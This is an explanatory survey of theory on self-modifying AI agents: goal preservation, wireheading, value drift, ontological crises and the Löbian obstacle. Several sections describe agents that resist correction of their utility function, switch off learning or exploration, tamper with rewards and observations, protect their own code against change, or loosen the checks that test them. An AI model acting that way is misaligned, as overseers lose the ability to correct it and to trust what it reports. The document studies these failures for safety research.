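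The result still holds if a hedonistic agent correctly predicts its future policies. It may know that it will play terrible chess, but its new utility function will give those games a perfect score. After the change, it may care only about staying in operation to keep receiving perfect scores, and Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent could be hard to stop. It might instead not care about being shut down. They do not work out which conditions lead to each outcome.

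The theorem about ignorant agents compares two policies that take the same actions in the world and differ only in one self-modification. Neither the percepts nor the utility function depends on the modification. The agent predicts the same future actions in both cases, because it assumes that its present policy will choose them. It therefore assigns both policies the same expected utility, so an optimal ignorant agent may make the modification or not.

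The main danger for an ignorant agent is an accident. An ignorant Mars rover could account for a rock that might break its wheels, because broken wheels change what happens when it tries to drive. But it would see no harm in a collision that damaged only the computer choosing its actions.

For a realistic agent, the theorem states that if the initial policy is optimal, every later policy the agent adopts will also choose optimal actions according to u₁. The proof is by induction:

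1. The initial policy is optimal by assumption.
2. Suppose that the policy at step t also acts optimally, and that it is considering a successor that would choose a worse action after some percept.
3. The agent gives every possible percept a probability above zero, so this flaw makes the successor's expected value lower than that of the initial policy.
4. An optimal policy does not choose the option with the lower value, so it rejects that successor. The policy at step t + 1 is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to the step after that.

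Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is almost a tautology, because they define good performance by the realistic value function. The theorem also shows that a series of modifications cannot lead a realistic agent to a worse policy, even if the agent chooses at random between options of equal value. Hibbard's proposition needed a rule for such ties. Everitt and colleagues point out that his proposition is true even of ignorant agents, since one of an ignorant agent's optimal policies never modifies itself.

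A realistic agent can still make changes that are harmless according to u₁, such as replacing slow code with faster code that gives the same results. Designers therefore need not add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function, and such a penalty could easily block useful changes too.

### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

Omohundro presents goal preservation as a consequence of pursuing any goal intelligently. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a philosophy paper arguing that instrumental rationality, which is about taking suitable means to one's goals, does not require an agent to preserve them. Suppose the chess agent gives up the goal of winning. Until then it has been taking the means to win, and afterwards it no longer has that goal, so there is no time at which it both has the goal and fails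 to pursue it.

One can reply that the agent still wants to win when it enters the command, and that entering the command is a bad way to win. The disagreement is then about whether an agent must use its current goal to judge all the effects of its present action, including those that occur after it has dropped that goal.

The theorems show that whether an agent would change its utility function depends on its design. A hedonistic agent can maximise its value function perfectly and still discard its original goal, so skill at maximising does not guarantee goal preservation. A realistic agent preserves its goal because its value function uses its current utility function to evaluate the whole future. Omohundro's argument therefore holds for realistic agents, but not for every sufficiently capable system.

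### What the theorems assume

The agents in these models know exactly what each modification will do. A real agent would have to learn this, perhaps by trying modifications it could not reverse. Everitt and colleagues name this knowledge as the next assumption to relax. They also assume that the agent finds the optimal policy, whereas *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) concerns agents whose reasoning is limited.

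Another assumption is that beliefs and utilities do not depend on self-modification itself. Two histories with the same chess moves and percepts have the same utility, and lead the agent to expect the same future percepts, even if the agent rewrote itself in one of them. This assumption fails if an opponent can read the agent's code and respond to changes in it. Hibbard also excludes that possibility by not letting the environment read the program. These conditions rule out Omohundro's retaliation case, in which the agent benefits from changing its utility function because others can see the new one. The theorems therefore do not show that an agent would keep its utility function when rivals can see it.

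The theorem about realistic agents also covers only the path the agent actually takes. A later policy could have terrible instructions for positions that arise only after a move the agent would never choose. An unexpected reply from the opponent does not take the agent off this path, because the agent gave every percept some probability. A hardware fault that made the agent play a move it had not chosen could take it off the path, and the theorem would then no longer apply.

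Many existing learning methods do not meet the conditions at all. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) sorts common methods of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, by the conditions they violate:

- A model-free agent learns directly which actions have led to reward. It does not predict future situations and score them with its current utility function.
- An off-policy agent, such as one that uses the Q-learning algorithm, learns the value of each action on the assumption that the best-known actions will follow. This ignores how a modification could change what it really does next.
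- An agent with a learned reward function might learn one that itself endorses self-modification.

The goal-preservation argument is thus a poor guide to how such systems would behave if they could modify themselves.

### Resistance to correction

The reasoning that stops a realistic agent from emptying its utility function also gives it a reason to keep a mistaken one. Suppose the designers of the chess agent decide that it should play instructive games with beginners instead of just beating them. If they replaced its utility function, it would win less often and earn, say, 0.3 per step as measured by the old function. The agent would value the correction at 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.3, compared with 6 for staying as it is, so it would give up any amount of utility less than 2.7 to prevent the replacement.

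The designers see a great difference between this change and the command that sets the utility to 1, but the agent can judge them only by its current utility function, and both lower the expected score under that function. Researchers call an agent's willingness to let people correct it *corrigibility*, and Everitt and colleagues list its absence among the drawbacks of realistic agents. Their theorem covers only modifications that the agent makes to itself, but the agent would resist modifications by people if it judged them with the same value function and had some way to interfere.

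A similar problem affects *value learning*, in which the agent learns its final utility function from experience instead of having designers specify it in advance. If learning works by replacing the current utility function with a better estimate, a realistic agent will prefer to stop learning, since its future self would otherwise pursue something else. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, observes that designers can't avoid this by giving the agent no initial values, because it would have no motivation to learn. He thinks the problem is worse for an agent that learns while it works, because its current values have many opportunities to influence what it learns.

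One way round this is to put the uncertainty inside a utility function that never changes. Daniel Dewey's 2011 proposal, which *Model-based Utility Functions* discusses, gives the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each based on what it has observed. Learning changes the probabilities but not the overall function, so a realistic agent has no reason of this kind to switch learning off. The designers still have to decide which observations count as evidence for which goal, and the agent will resist correction if they get that wrong.

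Realistic agents may also stop exploring. Designers often make an agent explore by having it try a random action some of the time, in case its beliefs about the best action are wrong. Suppose the chess agent plays a random move in 5 per cent of steps and expects such moves to earn 0.1. This lowers its expected average from 0.6 to 0.575 a step, and its expected total from 6 to 5.75, so it would remove the exploration routine if it could. That is the right choice if its beliefs are accurate, but if they are wrong, it may have removed the routine that would have revealed the mistake.

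### Corrupting the input to a utility function

The chess agent's utility at each step is the reward it has just received. It can therefore also get a perfect score by altering the chess program to always send a reward of 1. This leaves the utility function unchanged, and a realistic agent values the plan at 10, compared with 6 for honest play. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule this out. They use the term *wireheading* only for interference with incoming evidence or rewards, which they do not count as self-modification.

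The term "wireheading" comes from experiments in which rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains pressed a lever to stimulate those centres and neglected to eat. Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's utility is the number in the register, the robot can increase that number without playing. He argues that the problem disappears if the utility function refers to winning games in the world.

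In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied input corruption using an imaginary device called a *delusion box*, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. They considered four agents that differ in what they maximise. A reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward, a goal-seeking agent tries to bring about a specified series of observations, a prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation correctly, and a knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible.

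For the reinforcement-learning agent, let P be its probability that the box exists and r the average reward it expects without using it. Trying the box is worth at least P a step. Not trying it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that the agent would get the full reward if there were no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

P > 1/(2 − r)

With an honest reward of 0.6, that happens once the agent is about 71 per cent sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau argue that the goal-seeking agent would use the box to produce the observations it needs, and the prediction-seeking agent would use it to make its observations easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent would not use it consistently, because it learns little from observations it has written itself.

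They remark that the Gödel machine design would not prevent an agent from using the box. If the machine's utility is the sum of its rewards, a proof that the box increases that sum can be valid. The rule that protects the utility function from changes does not apply, because using the box does not change the function.

Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility from the agent's learned model of the environment instead of directly from its observations. In one of his examples, the agent scores 1 when it correctly predicts the next value of a variable it can observe directly. The variable stays the same for four steps at a time, then takes a random value. By watching it, the agent can be certain of three predictions out of four and right half the time on the other, for an average score of 0.875. If the agent kept overwriting its observations, it could no longer follow the variable and would average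 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone.

Hibbard supports this remedy with two small examples and does not claim a general proof. The designers must also describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model, and do so well enough for the agent to find it in that model later. If the environment is deterministic, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs its observations, so it loses this reason not to tamper with them.

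### Agents that can lose their own code

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's program, which makes the agent mortal. For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its program is the original one and 0 otherwise. This agent will stop exploring in some environments. If it comes to believe that an action would make the environment delete its program for a step, it may never try that action again, even if the danger has passed.

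Ring and Orseau argue that a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can behave exactly like the survival agent. In their analysis, the agent's program can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to give a reward of 0. With its original program, the agent can use the box to get a reward of 1 at every step. Its reward is then 1 exactly when its program is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function. Whatever task its designers gave it, the agent would spend its time preventing changes to its code.

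The prediction-seeking agent faces a harder choice because it must hide the real world from itself to make its observations predictable, and it may then miss a threat to its program. The goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place before using the box, or it might pursue its goal without the box. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its program, but only so that it can keep learning. Ring and Orseau present their results as statements with supporting arguments because not all of the arguments are full proofs.

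Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence because it behaves as intended. But it has no built-in reason to do anything useful with what it learns, or to avoid harm while learning it. It avoids the delusion box because its goal is to gain knowledge, and most designers want systems that do something else.

An agent can also damage itself without changing its goal or its inputs. Orseau and Ring (2011) introduced the *Simpleton Gambit* in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* to ask whether agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. In the version described on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, the agent is offered a very high reward if it makes itself unable to do anything except a default action. An agent that maximises utility should accept if the offer is genuine.

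Suppose the offer would give the chess agent 0.9 a step forever, for a total of 9, but the agent is only 70 per cent sure the offer is genuine. If the offer is false, the default move will earn 0.1 a step, for a total of 1. Accepting is worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6, which is more than the 6 the agent expects from honest play. A realistic agent would accept, and in the 30 per cent of cases where the offer was false, it could no longer act on what it had learned.

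## How can goals drift when the agent wants to keep them?

Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent knows exactly what each rewrite will do and always picks the best one. Over successive modifications, an agent without those abilities may suffer *value drift*, a change in the goals it acts on that it would not endorse if it judged by its original goals.

### Small errors over many rewrites

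Suppose each rewrite of the parcel robot has a small probability e of corrupting its utility function by accident. If the errors are independent, the original function survives n rewrites with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

For small e, this depends almost entirely on the product of e and n, which is the expected number of errors:

| Probability of error per rewrite | Number of rewrites | Probability that the goal survives |
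|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 10 million | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 1 billion | 99% |

The last row comes from solving (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.99 for n = 10⁹, which gives e of about 10⁻¹¹. Testing could hardly establish a rate that low, because engineers would need about 300 billion tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of it. The tests would also have to resemble the rewrites the robot will actually make.

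Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013) that self-modifications should not each add a significant, independent probability of catastrophe. He considers statistical tests unsuitable for rewrites that could affect how an agent represents or interprets its goals. He is interested in proofs because a valid proof from true axioms adds no risk of its own, so an agent could rely on a billion of them as safely as on one. He does not expect proofs to make a system absolutely safe, and he thinks they suit only some kinds of self-modification at some stages of development.

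In principle, an agent could have a lasting guarantee without proof. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 measured how intact the robot's goal was, with 0 meaning the goal was lost for good. If no rewrite lowered the expected value of this number, the probability of never losing the goal would be at least the number's starting value. But nobody has such a measure for a real system, and even with one, an agent would need grounds for believing that each rewrite met the condition.

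### When errors are not independent

The formula needs less than full independence. It is enough that each rewrite has a probability e of corrupting the goal *if no earlier rewrite has done so*. If this probability changes over time, the goal survives with probability

(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ)

An agent that gets better at rewriting itself could keep its goal's chance of survival high. If the first rewrite has a 1 per cent chance of error and each later one has half the chance of the one before, the goal has about a 98 per cent chance of surviving forever. But the chance of error has to fall quickly. If it is 1 per cent divided by n on the nth rewrite, the goal has an 87 per cent chance of surviving a million rewrites, and this keeps falling towards zero as the rewrites continue.

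The probability of error could also rise. Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) compares bugs in self-improving software to mutations. Bugs that don't harm performance are hard to detect, so they can build up over many generations until the software malfunctions or misjudges the quality of its next version. After that, earlier error rates no longer predict later ones.

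Errors can also share a cause. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the robot's axioms are false in a way that lets bad rewrites through, and there is no other source of error. The goal then has a 99 per cent chance of surviving any number of rewrites. Proofs are attractive because the risk does not build up with each rewrite, but all of it then depends on the axioms.

The calculation also treats every error as fatal. Some errors might shift a weight in the utility function by only, say, 0.001 per cent of its original value. A million such shifts would typically add up to about 1 per cent if their directions were random, but to ten times the original value if they all went in the same direction. Drift in a single direction is plausible if the agent keeps the rewrites that do best on a flawed test, because the test would give higher scores to the same kind of error each time.

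### Error correction and rollback

Regular correction can keep small errors in a goal from building up. If each rewrite adds an error of at most 0.001 and a correction then removes a tenth of the accumulated error, the total never exceeds 0.01. Ben Goertzel's *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) proposes something similar, using the contraction mapping theorem to design an additional goal that steers the system step by step towards stable top-level goals. By that theorem, if an operation always brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion, repeating it leads to a single resting point. The system may not have started at that point, so a stable goal is not necessarily the original one.

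Ordinary error correction is very effective for a utility function stored as a separate piece of text. The robot could keep three copies and, after each rewrite, replace any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted during a rewrite, the chance that at least two are corrupted at once is about 3 × 10⁻¹². The goal therefore has about a 99.7 per cent chance of surviving a billion rewrites.

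Copies don't help if the rewriting code writes the same mistake into all three. They also preserve only the goal's text, so if a rewrite changes the code that recognises parcels, the agent will get the wrong count even with three perfect copies of "count the sorted parcels". A neural network may have no separate text to copy, because any goals it has may be spread across the same weights as its other abilities.

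Rollback, or restoring an earlier version after a bad rewrite, depends on noticing that the rewrite was bad. To reduce an error rate from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a check would have to catch 99.999 per cent of errors. It would also have to run before the new utility function took over, or in a separate system, because otherwise the robot would use its corrupted function to decide whether to go back.

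Yampolskiy asks whether self-improving software needs some permanently fixed parts, such as its encoded goals and its verification module. He compares these to stretches of DNA that are almost identical across related species. A proof of safety applies only to one version of the code, so the system would have to prove its safety again after each change. He suspects that this would be easier for a small change than for a new program. Designers can also allow fewer rewrites. *SAHOO* (2026), a study of repeated self-improvement in AI systems, suggests stopping after five to seven cycles.

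### Agents that choose slightly worse than the best

An agent's goals can also drift without any bug, because its choices are only nearly the best. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak take the model used by Everitt and colleagues and drop its assumption of perfect rationality.

They define an *ε-optimiser* as an agent whose choice has an expected value at most ε below the best available. If it cannot modify itself, it stays within ε of the best in every situation. If it can, its expected loss at step t, measured from that step onwards, can be as large as

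ε/γᵗ⁻¹

until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), which is everything the agent could have gained. The proof takes only a few lines:

1. Suppose the policy in force at step t loses an expected value of δ from then on.
2. At step 1, the agent discounts that loss to γᵗ⁻¹δ.
3. The agent's first choice was within ε of the best, so γᵗ⁻¹δ is at most ε.
4. Therefore δ is at most ε/γᵗ⁻¹.

The chess agent with γ = 0.9 has a maximum total of 10. If ε is 0.01, it could install a series of successors that play perfectly for 66 steps and as badly as possible ever after. Seen from the first step, the bad play reduces the total by 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is within the permitted error. At step 67, the agent loses all the reward it could still have earned. With γ = 0.99 and an error that is the same fraction of the maximum, the bad play would start after about 690 steps.

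The formula gives an average over what the agent might observe. After an unlikely observation, the loss can be total much sooner. If the opponent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a certain first reply, a successor that fails completely after that reply has an expected loss of 0.001 × 9 = 0.009. The chess agent could install such a successor on its first move.

Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that always choose the best option according to slightly wrong information. Their losses have a fixed limit, whether or not they can modify themselves. The last column below again uses γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01:

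| Imperfection | Limit on the loss | Example, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices worth up to ε less than the best | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, capped at 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 10 from step 67 |
| Utility at each step wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Probabilities of percepts wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |

The second and third kinds of agent reject any successor that would do worse by their own standards, so they don't get worse over time. Their standards are slightly wrong but stay the same.

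Self-modification also does not increase the loss from an agent that discounts the future too heavily, although that loss can be enormous from the start. Suppose the designers use a discount factor of 0.99 but give the agent one of 0.9. The agent will prefer seven perfect steps followed by nothing over seven wasted steps followed by perfection forever, because it values the first option at 5.2 and the second at 4.8. The designers value them at 6.8 and 93.2.

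How much the growing loss matters depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care less about later steps, the loss is small by their own standard, since it never exceeds ε when discounted back to the start. More probably, they chose the discount factor to make the calculations manageable and still care about what the agent does at step 67, in which case the growing loss is a serious problem.

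These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would do so badly. Playing perfectly and then terribly would be an odd plan for a merely careless agent. Their model also gives people no way to correct the agent, but human supervisors could step in if they noticed the bad play. An agent that knew about its own errors might also be more reluctant to modify itself, but Tětek and colleagues leave that question open.

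One remedy would be to require every successor to be within ε of the best when it takes over, without discounting its later mistakes. The loss could then never exceed ε. But designers would have to build this rule in, because the agent calculates that the later mistakes hardly matter and so has no reason to impose the rule itself.

### When the agent's model of the world changes

An agent's utility function can stop fitting what the agent knows, even if the agent makes no mistakes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers agents whose goals refer to things in their model of the world, or *ontology*. If such an agent replaces its model, its goal may have no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

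In one of his examples, an agent has learned classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its utility function is unchanged, but the agent can't apply it until it translates the function into the new model's terms.

De Blanc works through a much smaller case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

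His method looks for a translation that makes each model as good as possible at imitating the other. The agent should be able to take a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, predict the result of a move there, translate the prediction back and get nearly the right answer. The two models should also agree as closely as possible about what the agent will see. De Blanc's program started from random translations and improved them in small steps. The best result from ten runs was:

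| Cell in the new corridor | Matching cell in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The old utility function gave 1 to cell 4 and 0 to the others, so the translated function gives 1 to the new right-hand end and 0 elsewhere, which is the intuitive result.

The answer is less clear if the original goal was to stand in cell 3. In the old corridor, cell 3 was both the third cell from the left and the cell next to the right-hand end. In the new corridor, those are different cells. The translation gives a utility of 1 to the cell next to the end and about one half to the third from the left, so the agent would go to the cell next to the end. Its designers may have wanted the third from the left, but the old utility function doesn't specify which they meant. An agent that tries to keep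 its goal therefore has nothing to check the translation against.

The theorem about realistic agents avoids this problem because its utility functions score histories of actions and percepts, and a new model of the world does not change what counts as a percept. De Blanc accepts that this approach avoids ontological crises but finds it unsatisfactory because it brings back the problem of agents that manipulate their own inputs. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because a goal defined by a model can lose its meaning when the model improves. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard has the agent find its goal in whatever model it learns, but this is only a partial remedy because the match can still be ambiguous, as it is for cell 3.

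De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and the calculation is impractical for large ones. He suggests that programmers might specify a family of possible models and translate the utility function into all of them before switching the agent on. They could then inspect the translations, but only for models they had thought of in advance.

### Rewrites that damage learning

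A rewrite can also make the agent worse at learning how to achieve its goal, even if it changes neither the goal nor its meaning. In *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Charles Wang, Keir Dorchen and Peter Jin call this the *utility–learning tension*. An agent may accept a rewrite because it raises utility on current evidence, even though the rewrite removes the conditions the agent needs to learn reliably.

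Suppose the parcel robot must handle fragile parcels gently, and a worker has told it which of 20 parcels were fragile. It tries to predict fragility from density, using a polynomial that is positive for fragile parcels and negative for the rest. A polynomial of degree 1 allows one cut-off between fragile and sturdy, and each further degree allows one more switch between the two. The robot raises the degree whenever this improves its score on the 20 parcels. At degree 19 it can fit any labels for 20 parcels of different densities, even labels chosen by coin toss, so a perfect score is no evidence that it will classify the next parcel correctly.

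The *VC dimension* of a family of rules measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of examples for which the family can produce every possible set of labels. For polynomials of degree d it is d + 1, so it grows from 2 to 20 as the robot raises the degree from 1 to 19.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin consider the family of all rules that the agent could reach through rewrites it would accept. They prove that this family is learnable, in a standard sense, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. A family is learnable in this sense if some method, given enough examples, will probably find a rule almost as good as the best in the family. The number of examples needed must not depend on where the examples come from.

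The two halves of the proof use classical results. If the VC dimension is at most K, then with probability 1 − δ, the error of every rule on m examples is close to its true error. The gap is at most about

√((K + log(1/δ))/m)

so more examples always help. If the VC dimension is infinite, then whatever number of examples the agent has, the family can produce every possible labelling of a much larger set. The labels it has seen then put no limit on the others, and no fixed number of examples is enough for every source of data.

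Limiting each version of the agent separately is not enough. Even if each version uses one fixed rule, and so has a VC dimension of 0, an agent that can switch to any such version can reach every possible rule.

The theorem shows when the guarantee disappears, but an agent does not necessarily go that far. To show that an agent would, Wang, Dorchen and Jin assume that it can always find a more flexible family that fits the evidence at least as well. They also give it a utility function that directly rewards flexibility. A robot that cared only about fitting its 20 examples might stop at degree 19, though by then it would have learned nothing useful.

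Their agent is also short-sighted, because it accepts a rewrite once it proves that its utility will increase *immediately*. A realistic agent that foresaw the damage to its learning would count the parcels it would later mishandle and reject the rewrite. The tension is therefore mainly a problem for agents that judge rewrites by present scores, or that can't predict how a rewrite will affect what they learn later.

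When people use examples to teach an agent what they want, an agent that learns poorly can end up with the wrong goals. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* treats human feedback, written principles and safety tests as signals that an agent has to learn from. If the robot has become too flexible, correcting how it handles one parcel may not change how it handles similar ones. The robot may accept every correction and still not do what the worker wants.

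The theorem concerns a worst-case guarantee for examples drawn independently from an unchanging source. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that modern neural networks often generalise far better than such guarantees would predict, so learning can still succeed without the guarantee. But they argue that while a single flexible model may generalise well, an agent that keeps adding flexibility cannot count on generalising well each time.

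The proposed safeguard, *Two-Gate*, accepts a rewrite only if it reduces the error on separate validation data by more than a set margin and keeps the new rules within a family whose VC dimension has a fixed limit. With high probability, every accepted rewrite then lowers the true error by at least a chosen amount τ, which also limits the number of rewrites. If the robot starts with an error rate of 30 per cent, the best rule in the family has 10 per cent and τ is 2 percentage points, the robot can accept at most ten rewrites.

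In practice, designers would need a reliable way to estimate the flexibility of a complex program, especially one that changes several of its parts at once. They would also have to protect the two tests from the agent, which might gain utility by loosening them. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest making the tests unchangeable, enforcing them from outside the agent, or letting the agent change them only if it certifies that the limit on flexibility will still hold. The last option needs another safeguard to check the certificates, and they do not claim to have solved this regress.

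## Why can an agent not prove that its successor's proofs are sound?

An agent may be unable to prove that a rewrite of itself is safe, even if the rewrite preserves its goals, world model and ability to learn. This happens when the successor will also base its decisions on proofs, because the agent then has to show that whatever the successor proves will be true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 severely limits the agent's ability to show this.

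### Löb's theorem

The closest a theory can come to stating its own soundness is a list of claims of the form "if the theory proves A, then A". Let T be a theory with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A.

Conversely, if T can prove A, it can also prove "if T proves A, then A", because an if-then statement is true whenever its second half is true. T can therefore prove these claims only for the statements it can already prove.

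Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in a few steps. Suppose that T proves "if T proves A, then A".

1. Let T\* be the theory T with one extra axiom, "A is false".
2. T\* can combine this axiom with the claim "if T proves A, then A". It therefore proves "T does not prove A".
3. A contradiction in T\* would amount to a proof by contradiction of A in T. So "T does not prove A" is equivalent to "T\* is consistent", and T\* can prove this equivalence.
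4. T\* therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T\* must be inconsistent.
5. Since T\* contains a contradiction, T has a proof by contradiction of A.

Gödel's theorem is in turn the special case in which A is "0 = 1" and the claim amounts to the consistency of T.

Löb's theorem is stronger because it also rules out proofs of much more modest claims. Suppose the parcel robot only needs its theory T to be right about one statement about the new sorting routine's code, that the routine never jams. T still cannot prove "if T proves that the routine never jams, then it never jams" unless T already proves that the routine never jams.

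Löb was answering a question from another logician, Leon Henkin, about a sentence H that is equivalent to "T proves H". T proves "if T proves H, then H", because this is one half of the equivalence, so by Löb's theorem T proves H, even though H seems to have no content apart from its own provability. H differs in this way from Gödel's sentence G, which is equivalent to its own unprovability and which a consistent theory cannot prove.

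For any particular text t, T can still prove "if t is a proof of A, then A". If t is a proof of A, T can prove A by the same steps. If it is not, T can prove that by checking the text, which makes the statement trivially true.

The difficulty is in covering all possible proofs at once. The statement "for every t, if t is a proof of A, then A" is equivalent to "if there is a proof of A, then A", so Löb's theorem applies to it. A participant in *AI reflection problem*, a LessWrong discussion prompted by a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2011, pointed out that a self-modifying AI can confirm any particular proof its modified self might produce, but needs a guarantee about every such proof to have a reason to modify itself.

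### The suggester-verifier agent

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, described an agent simple enough to show exactly where this guarantee is needed. It makes one observation, takes one action, and has three parts:

- The *fallback policy* gives a default action for each observation. The default could be to do nothing, or to carry on with an old sorting routine.
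- The *suggester* is an intelligent program that the designers do not fully trust. It returns either an error or an action together with a formal proof that the action is at least as good as the default.
- The *verifier* checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise it takes the default action.

Let o be the observation, a the suggested action and f(o) the default action. The suggester has to prove the target theorem

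EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o))

where EU is expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent never has to calculate EU. It needs only a definition of EU in the language of its theory, so that the suggester can prove things about it.

The designers can argue informally that this agent is safe. It always takes either the default action or one that T proves is at least as good, so if everything T proves is true, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy. A faulty suggester may waste time or miss improvements, but the verifier will reject any harmful action it suggests.

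This argument relies on the designers' belief that T is sound. T might be ZFC, which most mathematicians trust. Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to be able to use the same argument when it considers building a successor of the same design.

### The argument for building a successor

In this model, building a successor is an action like any other. Keeping the present code is also a choice of successor. The agent's argument for building a new suggester-verifier agent goes as follows:

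1. The value of building the successor is the average value of what the successor will do after each possible observation, weighted by probability. The average also includes the possibility that damage to the machine stops it from working as designed.
2. If the successor always took its own default action, building it would be at least as good as the present agent's default action.
3. After any observation, the successor will take either its default action or an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
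4. **Whatever the successor proves is true.**
5. By steps 3 and 4, whatever the successor does will be at least as good as its default action.
6. By steps 1, 2 and 5, building the successor is at least as good as the present agent's default action.

The conclusion is the target theorem, so the verifier would approve the successor. Fallenstein and Soares assume steps 1 and 2, which concern the environment and the new fallback policy. The agent can prove step 3 by inspecting the successor's code. Only step 4 requires the agent to trust proofs it has not seen.

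Suppose the parcel robot's present default action is worth 0.40. It expects the following if it builds a successor that always takes the default action:

| What happens next | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Light parcels arrive | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Heavy parcels arrive | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The machine is damaged | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The average is 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.44, so step 2 holds. If step 4 also holds, the successor will depart from its default actions only for actions at least as good, and building it is worth at least 0.44. Without step 4, the robot cannot rule out that the successor will prove something false and take an action worth 0. It can then be sure only of the 0.02 from the case of damage, which is less than 0.40.

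### Why step 4 fails

Write T for the agent's theory and T′ for the successor's. For every observation and every action the successor could take, the agent needs to prove in T:

*If T′ proves that this action is at least as good as the default, then it is at least as good as the default.*

Suppose T and T′ are the same. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this claim about an action only if it already proves that the action is at least as good as the default. The claim has to cover every available action, including throwing all the parcels on the floor, so T could establish step 4 this way only by proving that the default is the worst possible action in every situation.

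The robot's default is to sort parcels, and some actions are worse than that, so a sound theory will not prove that every action does at least as well as the default. If every action did, the robot would not need a verifier.

The difficulty arises even if the successor has exactly the same code as the agent considering it. If T is sound, all six steps are true, but T still cannot prove step 4.

Designers cannot safely supply the missing step as an axiom. Gödel's methods let them write down a theory that extends ZFC and contains, for every statement A, the axiom "if this theory proves A, then A". But by Löb's theorem, the new theory proves every statement, including every target theorem, so the agent would approve any action that its suggester proposed with a proof.

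Fallenstein and Soares conclude that an agent using ZFC for both theories "is not able to rewrite itself". More precisely, it cannot justify the rewrite by this argument. In the parcel example, only two kinds of parcel can arrive, so the robot might be able to work out what its successor would do with each and check those two decisions without needing a general claim about the successor's proofs.

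That method fails when the successor can face more situations than the agent can examine in advance. It also defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor, since the agent would have to do the successor's thinking first. Researchers therefore usually impose the *Vingean principle*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, which requires an agent to justify its trust in a successor without predicting the successor's specific actions.

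### Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling agents

A proof-based agent cannot prove, in its own theory, that a successor using the same theory proves only true things. This limit is called the *Löbian obstacle*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in a 2013 draft paper. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the draft, credits Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano with substantially refining the work at a MIRI workshop in November 2012.

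Their basic agent has a goal that it either achieves or fails to achieve. It takes an action only after proving that the action will either achieve the goal or make no relevant difference. One possible action is to build another agent, and the question is whether it can approve one with the same rule and goal. If each agent in a series can approve the next for the same reasons, the design repeats like tiles. *Tiling* is the property that an agent with certain features is not motivated to change those features in itself or its successors.

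The parent can read its successor's code and prove:

*The successor will act only if it has proved that the action is safe.*

What the parent needs is:

*The successor will act only if the action is safe.*

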